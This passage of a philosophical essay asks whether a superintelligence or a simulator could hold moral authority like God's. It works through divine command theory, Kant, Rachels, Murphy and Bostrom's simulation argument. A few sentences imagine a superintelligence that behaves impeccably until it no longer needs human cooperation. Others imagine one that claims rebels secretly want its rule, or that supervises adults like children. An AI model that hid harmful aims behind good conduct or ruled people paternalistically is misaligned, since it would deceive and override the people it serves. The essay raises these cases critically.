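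Evans gives another example, in which a hiker lost near the border between Iraq and Iran sees a sign that forbids him to leave the path. He doesn't know who put it there, but he may reasonably think he is obligated to stay on the path. The example is persuasive because the hiker knows that someone governs the area. An atheist has no such background belief about her conscience. She might think there is a ten per cent chance that God is behind it, and that it would be safer to obey. But if she takes that possibility seriously, she might also have to consider that a demon is behind it. Danaher adds that God could presumably have made it clear who was speaking.

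### Obligations without a commander

Wielenberg, whose view Danaher groups with other recent forms of moral realism, thinks that moral obligations don't need a commander. He holds that basic moral truths are like mathematical truths: they are necessary, they don't depend on what anyone thinks, and nothing more basic explains them. In every possible world, the ten-year-olds' suffering makes it wrong to sacrifice them, so Wielenberg can reach the verdict that Adams can't.

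His view also has problems. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it is hard to see how that could have given us true beliefs about such abstract facts. Defenders reply that evolution made us sensitive to pain and pleasure, which are connected with good and bad. Wielenberg also says that an act's ordinary features cause its moral features. The Stanford entry points out that this is the same sort of causation that looked mysterious in Quinn's theory.

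In a 2022 paper, Wielenberg argues that even a social theory of obligation like Adams's can do without God. Even if obligations require somebody who is entitled to hold us accountable, as Adams holds, other people are often entitled to do that. If you break my window, I can rightly demand that you pay for it without God's backing.

Adams would say that human demands are too patchy and too often wicked to account for all of morality, which is a good reason not to identify obligation with whatever people happen to demand. But people could be entitled to hold a torturer accountable even in a society where nobody did. An artificial superintelligence that took part in our moral life might be entitled to do so too, as one member of the community among many.

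### Putting another being in God's place

Adams says fairly precisely what makes God's demands binding, so we can check whether a simulator or an artificial superintelligence that ordered a weekly fast would meet the same conditions.

**Goodness.** Adams's God is wise and understands us completely. He is also just, as a good judge is, in that he tries to get at the truth and doesn't punish people for things they haven't done. A superintelligence might be wise and just in these ways, and a simulator could look up the facts of any case. But neither would be good by definition. We would have to find out whether it was good, and a clever being might fool us. Even a good being might not stay that way. If an update made a superintelligence cruel, its orders would no longer meet the condition.

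**Love.** On one understanding, God's love means wanting what is good for each of us, impartially. A machine could perhaps love us in this sense even if it felt nothing. A simulator could love us too, but our world gives us some reason to doubt it. Theists have spent centuries explaining why a loving God allows children to get cancer, and the same problem arises for a loving simulator that could cure them by editing a file.

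Adams says we must have reason to value our relationship with whoever commands us. He mentions that God created us, made a covenant with us and has a long history with religious communities. A simulator may have created us, but if it has never made itself known, we have no shared history with it to value. A superintelligence might meet the condition better, because people could work with one for years, come to trust it and have good reason to be glad of it. The relationship wouldn't count if the machine had simply engineered our affection.

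A superintelligence could meet the condition that a command be communicated more easily than God could. It could speak to everyone in their own language, say plainly that it was giving an order and prove who it was, so Danaher's objection would hardly arise. A silent simulator would not meet the condition at all. If it had built a dislike of Wednesday lunches into our brains, it would have caused a feeling without commanding anything, as in Wielenberg's reply to Peoples.

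Suppose that a superintelligence is wise, just and loving, that we rightly value our relationship with it, and that it tells us all to fast on Wednesdays. On Adams's theory, we would have a real reason to do so, like our reason to meet the reasonable demands of a community we are glad to belong to. We might well have an obligation in the pre-moral sense. But moral obligation couldn't consist in the machine's commands, because torture was wrong long before anybody built a computer. Simulators face a similar problem, since torture is presumably also wrong in the simulator's own world, where the simulator may be just another inhabitant.

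There could also be more than one such being. Adams himself thinks equally loving Gods might command different things. If one kind and wise superintelligence told us to fast on Wednesdays and another told us to eat on Wednesdays and fast on Thursdays, we couldn't tell from their kindness and wisdom which to obey.

Adams's identification of God with the Good is meant to rule out any other good and loving being as the source of moral obligation. If God is the standard of goodness, there can be only one such being, and everything else is good by resembling him. A superintelligence that became wiser or kinder would resemble God more closely, but it still wouldn't qualify.

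Adams's case for treating God differently depends on his claim that God is the standard of goodness, which Morriston found the hardest part of the theory to defend. If kindness and justice make anyone who has them good, then God is the best example of goodness and not the standard for it. A perfectly kind and just superintelligence would then be good in the same way that God is. Adams would have to accept that its commands also create obligations, or find another reason why only God's do.

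A believer who accepts all of Adams's theory could still think that people ought to fast when the superintelligence tells them to. Adams thinks God backs a large proportion of the obligations that human institutions create. If people had set up the superintelligence to make certain decisions for them, God might want them to respect those decisions too. They would then have to fast for much the same reason that they have to obey a town's parking rules.

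## Rachels and Murphy: the case against a natural duty to obey God

Adams tried to explain how a loving God's commands could oblige us. Two centuries earlier, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant had argued that morality can't come from anybody else's will, however perfect. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant calls a will autonomous when it gives itself its law, by acting only on principles it could also will everyone to follow, and heteronomous when its law comes from somewhere else.

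Kant thinks heteronomous rules are always conditional. "Don't lie if you want to keep your good name" gives a man who doesn't care about his reputation no reason to be honest, but he still shouldn't lie. If people ought to fast only because they want to please or placate a superior being, then anyone who wants neither has no obligation to fast.

A believer may answer that God's will is different because it is perfect. Kant replies that we can't perceive God's perfection directly and have to work it out from our own concepts, above all our concept of morality, so explaining morality by God's will would be circular. If we leave morality out of our idea of God, we are left with a being that wants glory and domination and has frightening powers of revenge. Kant thinks a system based on such a will would be directly opposed to morality.

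Adams could escape the charge of circularity. Just as people could recognise water before chemists explained what it was, we might use our ideas of right and wrong to recognise God and then explain wrongness in terms of his commands. But this works only if there is a perfectly good being to recognise. A being superior only in power would be the frightening being Kant describes.

Kant didn't reject the idea of God as a lawgiver. Hare (2000), in *Kant on Recognizing our Duties as God's Commands*, points out that Kant tells us to regard our duties as divine commands. Hare explains this with a distinction from Kant's lectures of 1775–80, where he says, "No one, not even God, can be the author of the laws of morality". These laws don't come from any will, but God can declare that they agree with his will and impose on everyone the obligation to follow them.

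On Hare's reading, humans don't create the moral law either. He disagrees with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a principle binds us because we endorse it on reflection. Korsgaard concedes that a Mafioso who could reflectively endorse killing would have an obligation to kill, though she adds that he has a deeper obligation to give up that role. If human endorsement could create obligations out of nothing, it would be as arbitrary as the will of Bass's creator Clod.

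Kant also describes a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings who make and obey the moral law. According to Hare, only a completely independent being, with no needs and unlimited power, could be its head. A superintelligence that needed electricity would be an ordinary member, subject to the same laws as us.

### What Abraham should have said

In the book of Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and an angel stops him after he has picked up the knife. Kant thought Abraham should have refused. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he suggests a reply that begins, "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain". In the rest of the reply, Abraham says he isn't certain the voice is God's, and never could be, even if it rang down from the visible sky.

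Nica (2017), in *Modern Perspectives on Faith*, finds two objections in this reply. One is that our senses can't identify God, so Abraham could never know that God was speaking. The other is that a morally perfect God wouldn't order anyone to kill an innocent person, so Abraham could know that God *wasn't* speaking.

*Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct* (Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009) uses railway tracks to illustrate the objection about the senses, although it goes on to defend Abraham. Suppose one track is a thousand miles long and another is infinite. To someone standing between them, both run to a vanishing point, and she can't tell which is infinite. Similarly, if a being moved the Moon, we would know that it was far more powerful than we are, but not whether its power had limits. So no display of power could show us that we were dealing with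 God rather than a simulator.

Nica objects that God could hide a good purpose behind an apparently evil command, just as a demon could make evil look good. So perhaps Abraham couldn't be sure that the voice wasn't God's, but he only needed to be surer that killing Isaac was wrong than that God had told him to do it. Morriston's Abe was in the same position.

This comparison doesn't give people a reason to disobey every mysterious voice. Nobody is certain that fasting on Wednesdays is wrong, so someone who hears a voice ordering a fast can't answer as Kant wanted Abraham to, though Kant's reply doesn't give her a reason to fast either.

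### Rachels on worship

The American philosopher James Rachels turned the conflict between obedience and autonomy into an argument that God doesn't exist. Rachels (1971), in *God and Human Attitudes*, opens with Kant's remark that grovelling on the ground is beneath human dignity, even as a way of showing reverence for heavenly things. In a 1997 revision, *God and Moral Autonomy*, the argument goes like this:

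1. If any being is God, it is fitting to worship him.
2. Worshipping a being means giving up one's role as an autonomous moral agent, so it is never fitting to worship anyone.
3. So no being is God.

Rachels devotes most of his argument to defending step 2. He denies that worship is just awe, since an eclipse or a performance of *King Lear* can fill people with awe. He compares worship to the ceremony in which an English prince kneels before the queen, swears loyalty and receives a crown. She could break an egg into his palm instead, and as long as everyone understood the custom, he would still become a prince and take on a prince's duties. A worshipper likewise takes on the role of a child of God, which governs how he lives for the rest of the week.

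Rachels argues that the role requires total obedience because "God" is a title, like "king" or "president". Calling someone king acknowledges some claim to our obedience, while calling a being God acknowledges an unlimited one. Abraham bargained with God over Sodom, and God agreed to spare the city for the sake of fifty righteous people, then forty-five, and eventually ten. But Abraham kept apologising for his presumption, and Rachels thinks he was right that a worshipper has no right to bargain.

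A moral agent can't accept such a role, because she has to do what she herself judges to be right. Rachels allows that she may sometimes follow advice blindly, for instance when she has no time to think. But she can't resolve to follow someone's orders whatever they are, even when they go against her conscience.

If Rachels is right, no being has an unlimited claim to obedience, but his argument doesn't rule out limited claims. A superior being might tell people to fast once a week and accept that they will refuse any wicked command. It wouldn't be asking anyone to stop thinking morally. Rachels would say that such a being wasn't God, but a simulator or a superintelligence isn't God either, and the being might still have some authority.

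Critics of divine command theory sometimes draw a more general conclusion from human autonomy. *Moral Autonomy and Divine Commands* (Coulter 1989) describes them as arguing that nobody can be obligated to do something simply because God has commanded it. That conclusion doesn't follow from what Rachels says about moral agency. If I promise to let you choose the restaurant, I may have to eat Thai food simply because you said so. I haven't given up my autonomy, since I can see for myself why I should keep the promise. Someone who could see why she should obey God within certain limits would be no less autonomous.

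### Quinn's reply

Philip Quinn (1975) argues in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* that even unlimited obedience is compatible with autonomy. He considers Rachels's argument unsound and the puzzle behind it not very hard to solve. He replies that a perfectly good God would command only what an autonomous moral agent could accept, so a worshipper could promise to obey all of God's commands without promising to do anything wrong.

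Rachels considers an objection of this kind in the 1997 version. He answers that we have to use our own moral judgement before we can recognise a being as God, because we must check that it is perfectly good, and to do that we have to judge its commands. If a command seems wrong by our best judgement, we have good reason to withhold the title "God" from whoever gave it.

I think this answer helps Quinn. If "God" is a title, then promising to obey God isn't the same as promising to obey a particular voice, just as a soldier who swears to obey the king hasn't sworn to obey an impostor. The worshipper can promise to obey God whatever he commands and still use her conscience to decide whether a voice is God's, so she hasn't given up moral thinking.

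The case is harder when her conscience disagrees with a being she has excellent reason to think is God. She might conclude that she has made a mistake. But that would be her own judgement about which of them is more likely to be wrong, and Rachels already allows people to trust a good adviser in particular cases.

Quinn's reply depends on God being perfectly good, but we may be unable to verify that a superior being is good at all. In a footnote, Rachels admits that we could never be sure a being was perfectly good, because we would have to examine everything it did and commanded. But he thinks that if we had seen it do many good things and no evil ones, we could reasonably accept that it was perfectly good until we learned otherwise.

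A long record of good behaviour is sensible evidence about a neighbour, who would find it hard to keep up a pretence for thirty years, but it wouldn't help us tell a good superintelligence from one that planned to harm us later. The deceiver could behave impeccably until it no longer needed our cooperation. A simulator might also be able to delete our memories of its worst acts, or adjust our consciences so that we approved of them.

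So nobody could safely promise such a being what Quinn's worshipper promises God. "I'll obey this machine whatever it says" is a promise to obey a particular speaker, and Rachels is right that a moral agent can't make it. The agent could still follow the machine's harmless orders while keeping the right to refuse others.

### Murphy's two theses

Rachels asks whether any being could have an unlimited claim to our obedience. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), Murphy asks whether God has even ordinary practical authority over everyone he created, and answers that he doesn't. He arrives at this answer by separating two claims about God's commands:

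- The compliance thesis is that whenever God commands people to do something, they have decisive reason to do it.
- The authority thesis is that God's commands themselves give people decisive reasons.

Murphy accepts the compliance thesis, and his argument for it relies on what a sincere command implies. If I sincerely order you to leave a building, I imply that you have decisive reason to leave. I might be lying or mistaken, but God can't lie or be mistaken. So if God tells you to leave, you can be certain that you have decisive reason to leave.

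Even if you always have decisive reason to do what God commands, the command may not be what gives you that reason. A perfect fire alarm rings whenever there is a fire and never otherwise. Everybody has decisive reason to leave when it rings, but the reason is the fire. Hadsell explains that practical authority requires the command itself to be at least part of what makes the act right.

The difference matters when the command is to do something morally neutral, like fasting on Wednesdays. Suppose God has no authority over a woman and she has no other reason to fast. If the compliance thesis is true, God won't tell her to fast, because that would falsely imply that she had a reason to. He could first change her circumstances, for instance by making the fast protect her neighbours from a disease. But he couldn't make it right for her to fast just by telling her to.

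Even the compliance thesis isn't true of a superintelligence or a simulator, which could lie or make mistakes.

### Why perfection isn't enough

Hadsell agrees with Murphy that a being with every perfection need not have authority. God's complete knowledge makes him a perfect theoretical authority, but not a practical one. His power lets him change what we have reason to do, but this doesn't give him authority, since Hart's gunman can do the same without having any.

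Goodness doesn't create a duty to obey either. Hadsell imagines a personal trainer who would change our lives enormously for the better if we did what he told us. We would have every reason to sign up, but until we do, he can't make it our duty to do fifty press-ups. If he is kind, we needn't worry that he'll abuse his authority once we give it to him.

The philosophers David Baggett and Jerry Walls argue that there are no good grounds for doubting a perfect being's authority, so we ought to accept God as an authority. But "accept" is ambiguous. We can accept that the Earth is round, which is true whatever we think, or accept a job offer, which doesn't bind us until we accept it. Hadsell replies that God's perfection shows only that it would be unreasonable not to put ourselves under his authority.

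Murphy also rejects the view that authority is itself a perfection, which a perfect being would have by definition. One reason to doubt this view is that God would apparently have been no less perfect if he had created nobody, and then he would have had nobody to command. A defender could answer that the perfection is authority over whoever happens to exist. But the defender would then have to explain how a being could have authority over others just by being great, which is the point in dispute.

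We also can't assume that a perfect being would look after us. In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Murphy argues that our welfare gives God justifying reasons to promote it but not requiring ones. A requiring reason makes it irrational not to act unless something else counts against acting, while a justifying reason only makes acting a rational option. Duncan (2018), reviewing the book, imagines finding a button that would eliminate malaria. Not bothering to press it would be a serious failure in a human, but on Murphy's view God could leave malaria alone and still be perfect. Murphy thinks a perfect being has as much freedom of choice as possible, and that a requirement to promote our welfare would restrict it. He does think God could never *intend* evil, but Duncan finds it implausible that holiness rules this out and yet permits indifference to evil.

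If Murphy's conclusion may be correct, we can't safely infer that a superintelligence with flawless judgement would have to care about human welfare.

### Authority through submission

Murphy thinks God has authority over people who have submitted to him. Someone submits by letting God's decisions take the place of her own when she works out what to do. For example, a woman who has resolved to fast once a week might let God choose the day. If he chooses Wednesday, his choice settles the matter, just as her own would have. His command is now part of the reason she ought to fast on Wednesday.

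Murphy thinks a being has the authority to make some of our decisions for us only if we let it, because humans are "in large measure self-directing". We can understand what reasons there are, weigh them and decide what to do.

Murphy holds that everyone has decisive reason to submit to God, but it still matters whether they have done so. A worker may have excellent reason to join a union, but she doesn't owe its fees until she joins, so we can criticise her for not joining but not for being behind with her payments. Likewise, a man who refuses to submit to God may be unreasonable, and perhaps even blameworthy, but he doesn't break a duty to fast when he eats lunch on a fast day. If he has an obligation to submit, it can't come from God's authority over him, because God doesn't yet have any.

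Submission may be too easy to undo. Barbeyrac argued that nobody can bind himself because he could release himself whenever he liked. If a woman has merely let God choose her fasting day, it isn't obvious why she can't start choosing it herself again. Swan's covenant between God and the Israelites is harder to undo, because one party can't normally cancel an agreement just by changing its mind.

On Swan's view, people who have made no covenant with God still have duties. In Genesis, God tells Noah's family that he will hold people to account for taking human life. Swan responds to this passage that everyone already has reason to treat a rule against killing as obligatory.

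Submitting to a superintelligence would be much less reasonable than submitting to a perfect God. People might sensibly let a superintelligence decide how to route their traffic or when to plant their crops. But because it could be wrong or malicious, they would have good reason to limit what it could decide and to keep the right to withdraw. They would also need to know what they were agreeing to, since people who are tricked into submitting can hardly be said to have chosen it.

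### Are adults like children?

Hadsell agrees with Murphy that perfection isn't enough for authority, but doesn't think God has to wait for us to submit. On his view, God's parental duty to enter into a relationship with us already gives God the authority he needs to make us holy, because nobody can have a duty they are unable to fulfil. As evidence that parents have such a duty, Hadsell notes that when fathers abandon their children, people condemn them for refusing a relationship with someone they brought into existence.

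Hadsell considers a rebel who says she doesn't want to be holy, have a relationship with God or obey him. Hadsell replies that everyone's ultimate purpose is union with God, so deep down the rebel does want it. He compares her to an unusually disobedient child, whose parents keep their authority even if they know she will never improve.

In his reply, published in August 2026, Swan is willing to accept that the rebel is wrong about her own good, and perhaps deceiving herself. But adults often make mistakes about what is good for them, and this doesn't normally give anyone else the standing to oblige them to change course. The point is especially important for other superior beings, because a superintelligence could claim that everyone who rejected its rule wanted it deep down, and they would find this very hard to disprove.

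Locke thought that parental authority ends once children can reason for themselves. Hadsell isn't convinced, citing Rivka Weinberg's argument that parents expose their children to risks by having them, and since some of those risks last a lifetime, so does the parents' duty to reduce them. Swan distinguishes a lasting responsibility from a lasting right to command, and adds that some adults keep deferring to their parents. But they can stop, and if they do so respectfully, their parents have no grounds for complaint. The parents' authority in such cases looks much more like Murphy's authority through submission than like authority over a small child.

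Swan also thinks that adults should live under general rules that they have had a chance to consider. With his children, he might make one daughter finish her homework at the kitchen table and let her more reliable sister work wherever she likes. A superintelligence that knew everyone's weaknesses could give each of us personal orders, and these might work better than any general rule. Swan would still object that it was supervising us like children.

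Parents seem to have authority over their children because children can't yet run their own lives, not because of the size of the gap in ability. A slow-witted father can send his brilliant twelve-year-old to bed, but a brilliant professor can't do the same to her slow-witted neighbour, who can run his own life. So even a being as far above us as we are above toddlers might not be entitled to treat us like children. Swan says normal adults are mature enough to direct themselves even though their abilities are incomparably lower than God's.

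Hadsell points out that some teenagers are as mature as many eighteen-year-olds and still have to obey their parents. This suggests that the line between childhood and adulthood is partly conventional, but not that the gap in maturity is what matters, since such a teenager may be almost as mature as her parents.

Whether people can run their own lives depends partly on the world they live in. A six-year-old might be safe wandering around a quiet village but not beside a motorway. If superintelligent machines filled the world with dangers and contracts that no human could understand, adults might no longer be able to look after themselves without help. But they could need help without needing a ruler. A tourist who can't read the local language may depend completely on her guide, but she can still dismiss him. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can, unlike a toddler, ask how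 his previous patients have done and decide whether to trust him.

A sufficiently clever deceiver could take away even this ability, because we could no longer tell whom to trust. We would then be more like children, but that wouldn't give the deceiver a parent's authority over us. Similarly, when dementia leaves an adult unable to manage her own affairs, nobody becomes her guardian just by being cleverer than everyone else. A court may appoint a guardian, and it can remove one who abuses the position.

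## Simulators as creators and commanders, from 2003

Arguments about God's authority often mention a simulator only for comparison, as a being with God's power over our world but not his goodness. But simulators may really exist. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that we should take this possibility seriously and suggested that it might give everyone a reason to behave ethically.

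### The simulation argument

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once its technology is mature enough to give it enormous computing power. Such a civilisation could run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of people like its own forebears. He assumes that these people would be conscious if the simulation were detailed enough. He concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

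1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Suppose, for illustration, that only one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman and wants to run these simulations, but that it runs a million of them, each with as many people as a real history. There would then be a million simulated histories for every thousand real ones, so simulated people would outnumber the others by a thousand to one. Nearly everyone is therefore simulated, unless civilisations that run ancestor-simulations are extremely rare.

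If nearly everyone is simulated, we probably are too, because we can't tell from the inside whether we are. Bostrom points out that if everybody bet on being in a simulation, almost everybody would win.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three statements is true. In 2003 he suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly between them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025), he gives the hypothesis that we live in a simulation a "substantial probability" but avoids naming a number.

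In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers says there is at least a 50% chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible, and at least a 50% chance that, if they are, someone will create many of them. Multiplying the two gives at least a 25% chance that we live in a simulation. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) puts the probability at about 0.1% to 1%. Both figures are educated guesses.

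In discussing his second statement, Bostrom speculates that advanced civilisations might all come to think it wrong to run ancestor-simulations because the people in them suffer. He isn't convinced that creating a human race is immoral, and he notes that to prevent such simulations, a civilisation would also have to enforce a ban. If we live in a simulation, our simulators either saw nothing wrong with making us or went ahead anyway.

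### Reward and punishment at every level

Bostrom loosely compares simulators to gods. Simulators created the world we see, and they are more intelligent than we are. They are omnipotent in the sense that they can interfere in our world, even by breaking its physical laws, and omniscient in the sense that they can monitor everything that happens in it.

Simulators may live in a simulation too, and so may *their* simulators. Bostrom pictures these worlds as a stack, with unsimulated reality at the bottom. Everyone above that level is at the mercy of more powerful gods further down. He imagines a "naturalistic theogony" that would study this hierarchy and how it constrains the beings in it.

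Nobody can be sure of living in the basement, so everybody has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps by moral criteria and perhaps in an afterlife. Even the basement civilisation has this reason to behave ethically, because it can't know that nobody is watching. That strengthens everyone else's reason to do the same, and so on in a virtuous circle. Bostrom says that the result might be "a kind of universal ethical imperative", and that following it would be in everyone's own interest.

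The "imperative" Bostrom describes is a matter of prudence rather than duty. Suppose there is a 1% chance that we live in a simulation and, if we do, a 1% chance that the simulator rewards people for fasting on Wednesdays. The reward is worth 10,000 units, and a good lunch is worth one unit. The expected gain from fasting is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1 unit, which equals the value of the missed lunch. But if a simulator that punishes fasting equally heavily is just as likely, the expected loss is also one unit. The two cancel out, so people are one unit better off eating lunch.

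Obligations don't vary with expected reward in this way. If we use Chalmers's 25% for the chance of being in a simulation, the expected reward for fasting rises to 25 units. With 0.1%, the bottom of Schwitzgebel's range, it falls to a tenth of a unit. But a woman who has promised a friend to fast doesn't become 250 times more bound by her promise when her estimate rises from 0.1% to 25%. And if a man doesn't care about the reward, we can't blame him for eating, just as we can't blame him for not buying a lottery ticket.

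The possible rewards and punishments may not cancel out exactly. Bostrom notes that simulators might descend from humans who recognised familiar moral norms, which makes it slightly more credible that they would reward people for following those norms. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a simulator rewards kindness and a 1% chance that it rewards callousness. With the other numbers unchanged, kindness has an expected advantage of one unit. If saving a drowning stranger would ruin a coat worth five units, it would still be in your interest to save the coat, even though you obviously ought to save the stranger.

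Bostrom's virtuous circle has a similar problem. It depends on people at each level expecting their simulators to reward good behaviour. If they expected rewards for amusing cruelty instead, they would all have a reason to be amusingly cruel, and that circle could sustain itself just as well. Bostrom's circle is virtuous only because its simulators use moral criteria, and those criteria must come from somewhere other than the rewards.

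In *How to Live in a Simulation* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson drew advice from an early version of Bostrom's argument. He suggested that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, care less about others and try to be more entertaining. Bostrom thinks that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that others partly outweigh them. Bostrom's own advice is to do roughly what we should do anyway, such as brushing our teeth and being kind to people and animals.

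### Worship and authority

Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of you with a message that you are living in a computer simulation and a link to more information. If the simulator also used the window to tell everyone to fast on Wednesdays, people would know what their simulator wanted, but it would still be unclear whether they were morally obliged to do it.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers considers a simulator that created us and is all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good. He still wouldn't call her a god. He argues roughly as follows:

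1. A god in the genuine sense must be worthy of worship.
2. No qualities can make a being worthy of worship.
3. So even a perfect simulator isn't a god.

Chalmers would say the same about the God of the Bible. If that God exists, Chalmers would respect, admire and even be in awe of him, but wouldn't feel bound to worship him. A Christian critic's essay, *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, quotes this passage and objects that Chalmers gives no argument for his second premise, although most people in history have believed the opposite.

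This is a fair complaint. Chalmers could borrow Rachels's reason, that worshippers have to give up their autonomy, but he would then also need Rachels's claim that worship requires total obedience. Chalmers also says that a God who demands our worship doesn't deserve it, but a God might deserve worship without demanding it. Schwitzgebel calls a simulator a god whether or not it deserves worship, since Zeus counts as one, and he thinks this is a question about words.

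Even if Chalmers is right that no being is worthy of worship, a simulator might still have the authority to give orders about particular things. A lifeguard can order swimmers out of the water without being worthy of worship. The reverse is also possible, since on Murphy's view a perfect God could deserve worship and still have no authority over people who haven't submitted to him.

Sanford Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, asks why we should revere, obey or pray to a simulator. He says praying to one might work, but only as pleading with a powerful earthly ruler might. He says the same about the philosopher Eric Steinhart's proposal that God is an infinite, self-programming computer and the source of every simulation. Such a computer could be sadistic. Drob thinks even a god of all possible worlds would deserve veneration only if it were subject to the ethical order.

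The comparison with a ruler is a stronger argument against worship than against authority, because some rulers have legitimate authority without deserving veneration. Drob also argues that a God who issues commands and works miracles is unworthy of veneration because, for all we know, he could be a programmer. That doesn't follow, because our uncertainty about whether he is a programmer doesn't make him unworthy if he is in fact God.

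In his Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers compares a simulator to a demiurge, a lesser god who made this world but isn't in charge of everything and needn't be good or wise. He sees no particular reason to orient our ethics to a simulation, because "you don't get your ethics or your meaning from who created you". He thinks ethics and meaning come from ourselves, our consciousness and our interactions.

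If ethics comes partly from interactions, though, a simulator could take part in it by interacting with us, for example by using the window to ask for a favour or offer a bargain. It might then gain a claim on us, as any stranger can by making an agreement, and we would gain claims on it. A simulator that never communicates can't do any of this.

Bostrom's stack of worlds also makes it difficult to base authority on having the most power. Hobbes thought God keeps his right to rule because nobody can resist him. We can't resist our simulator, but it may have a simulator of its own that it can't resist, and it can't find out whether it does. If the beings in the basement, the unsimulated world at the bottom of the stack, gave us an order that conflicted with our simulator's, then by Hobbes's argument we should obey the beings in the basement.

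### Would a simulator be kind?

If a being must be good to have authority, as Burlamaqui and Robert Adams thought, we need some idea of what a simulator would be like. Schwitzgebel suggests looking at the world and working out what sort of being would have made it. The world contains the Holocaust, children with painful fatal diseases, and tooth decay. Either the simulator can't prevent these things or it prefers not to.

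A simulator that could build a world with billions of suffering people but couldn't give Hitler a heart attack would be pathetic. Schwitzgebel thinks it more likely that a being able to create our world could also adjust it. In that case, it may be a scientist who regards us as laboratory animals, or an artist whose audience finds our wars moving. In a shorter essay on the Blog of the APA, *If We're Living in a Simulation, The Gods Might Be Crazy*, he adds the possibility of a sadistic adolescent who could destroy us all by spilling a drink on his computer.

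Schwitzgebel concludes that our creators, if we have any, are cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. As in his work with Garza on robots, he holds that makers have duties to what they make, in this case a duty of benevolence. He thinks our world is worse if its creator neglects that duty than if our suffering comes from natural forces.

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that this is the old problem of evil, extended from God to creators in general. The usual defenses of God, such as that the good in our world outweighs the evil, are about as convincing for a simulator as they are for God. Chalmers suspects any creator of our world is at best morally imperfect, but he isn't sure that having one would make things worse for us. We already know how much suffering there is, and a creator might at least give us some hope of an afterlife.

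The two cases differ in one way that Chalmers doesn't mention here. Schwitzgebel, following David Hume, says that someone who already knows for certain that a perfectly good God exists may reasonably trust that suffering has a justification. Many theists think they have independent grounds for believing in God's goodness. Nobody has such grounds for believing in a simulator's goodness, so most of our evidence about it comes from the state of the world.

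Moral imperfection doesn't by itself rule out authority, since every human government is imperfect. But people could hardly justify submitting to the scientist or the artist by saying that either had their interests at heart.

### Responsibility inside a simulation

A person has an obligation only if others could blame them for failing to meet it. If simulated people are never responsible for what they do, they have no obligations to a simulator or to each other. A simulator seems to threaten their responsibility because it sets up everything that leads to their choices.

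In a related example from the free will debate, scientists send signals to the brain of a man called Plum to make him kill someone called White. Most people feel that Plum isn't responsible. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that there is no relevant difference between Plum and anyone else whose actions follow inevitably from past events and the laws of nature, so such people aren't responsible either.

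Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, uses simulations to turn this reasoning around:

1. If we are in a simulation, someone is manipulating us.
2. Living in a simulation doesn't take away our moral responsibilities.
3. We do live in a simulation.
4. So manipulation is compatible with moral responsibility.

Wen supports the first premise by pointing out that simulation and manipulation have the same structure. In both, one party sets up a starting state, which then develops under rules that don't depend on either party, and the other party acts while feeling in control.

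Wen gives two arguments for the second premise. One is that simulators would want us to be responsible, because responsibility helps make life meaningful, and people whose lives are meaningful work harder at whatever the simulator needs them to do. For example, someone will be more motivated to find a cure for cancer if the achievement would really be hers. But a simulator would get the same hard work from people who only *believed* they were responsible, so this argument doesn't show that we are.

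The other argument is better. We normally hold people responsible when they are agents, when their actions really take place, and when they belong to a society whose members resent and appreciate one another. A simulation can meet all three conditions. For example, a simulated Nobel committee can appreciate a simulated Mother Teresa. Wen admits that these conditions are strong signs of responsibility but don't guarantee it. Still, if people in an unsimulated world just like ours are responsible for what they do, it is hard to see why we would stop being responsible when we found out about a simulator.

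Wen assumes the third premise for the sake of argument, and the first is open to doubt. A simulator that sets some physical laws running may not know that Plum will ever exist, whereas the scientists want White dead. Wen replies that for Pereboom and his strictest opponents the manipulator's intentions make no difference, but other philosophers think they do. If those philosophers are right, we learn less about manipulation from the argument, but simulated people can still keep their responsibilities. A simulator that rewrote a man's thoughts halfway through a decision would be much more like the scientists, and Chalmers treats this kind of mind control as a separate problem from simulation.

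Someone can be responsible for an act without being answerable to everybody for it. Suppose a simulator gave a man a weak will and a love of sandwiches, knowing that he would eat them on Wednesdays, and then ordered him not to. The simulator would be in a poor position to complain. If he stole the sandwich, his neighbour could still blame him, because the neighbour didn't plan his failure. Evans's account suggests that an obligation to the simulator depends on its being entitled to hold us accountable. A simulator that planned our failures may lack that entitlement, even though we are responsible for them.

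We also can't have duties to people who don't exist. Bostrom considers simulations in which only one person is conscious and everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough to fool that person. If you were the conscious one, you could break a promise to a neighbour without wronging anyone. But most simulated people would live in one-person simulations only if these outnumbered full ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one. Bostrom also says it isn't obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. Other people don't matter less just because they are simulated. Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+* that conscious simulated beings can matter morally in roughly the way that humans do.

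### House rules

A simulator without authority could still trigger duties we already have, as the dictator's son does in Enoch's example. Suppose the program deletes a stranger whenever someone eats on a Wednesday. Once people know this, they mustn't eat on Wednesdays, because they already had a duty not to kill strangers.

Some possible house rules are less far-fetched. Bostrom reports Preston Greene's (2020) argument about experiments designed to find out whether we live in a simulation. The simulators may be studying how unsimulated civilisations develop. If we discovered that we were simulated, our history would stop resembling theirs, and the simulators might shut us down. A physicist who ran such an experiment would therefore put everyone else at risk. For example, a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

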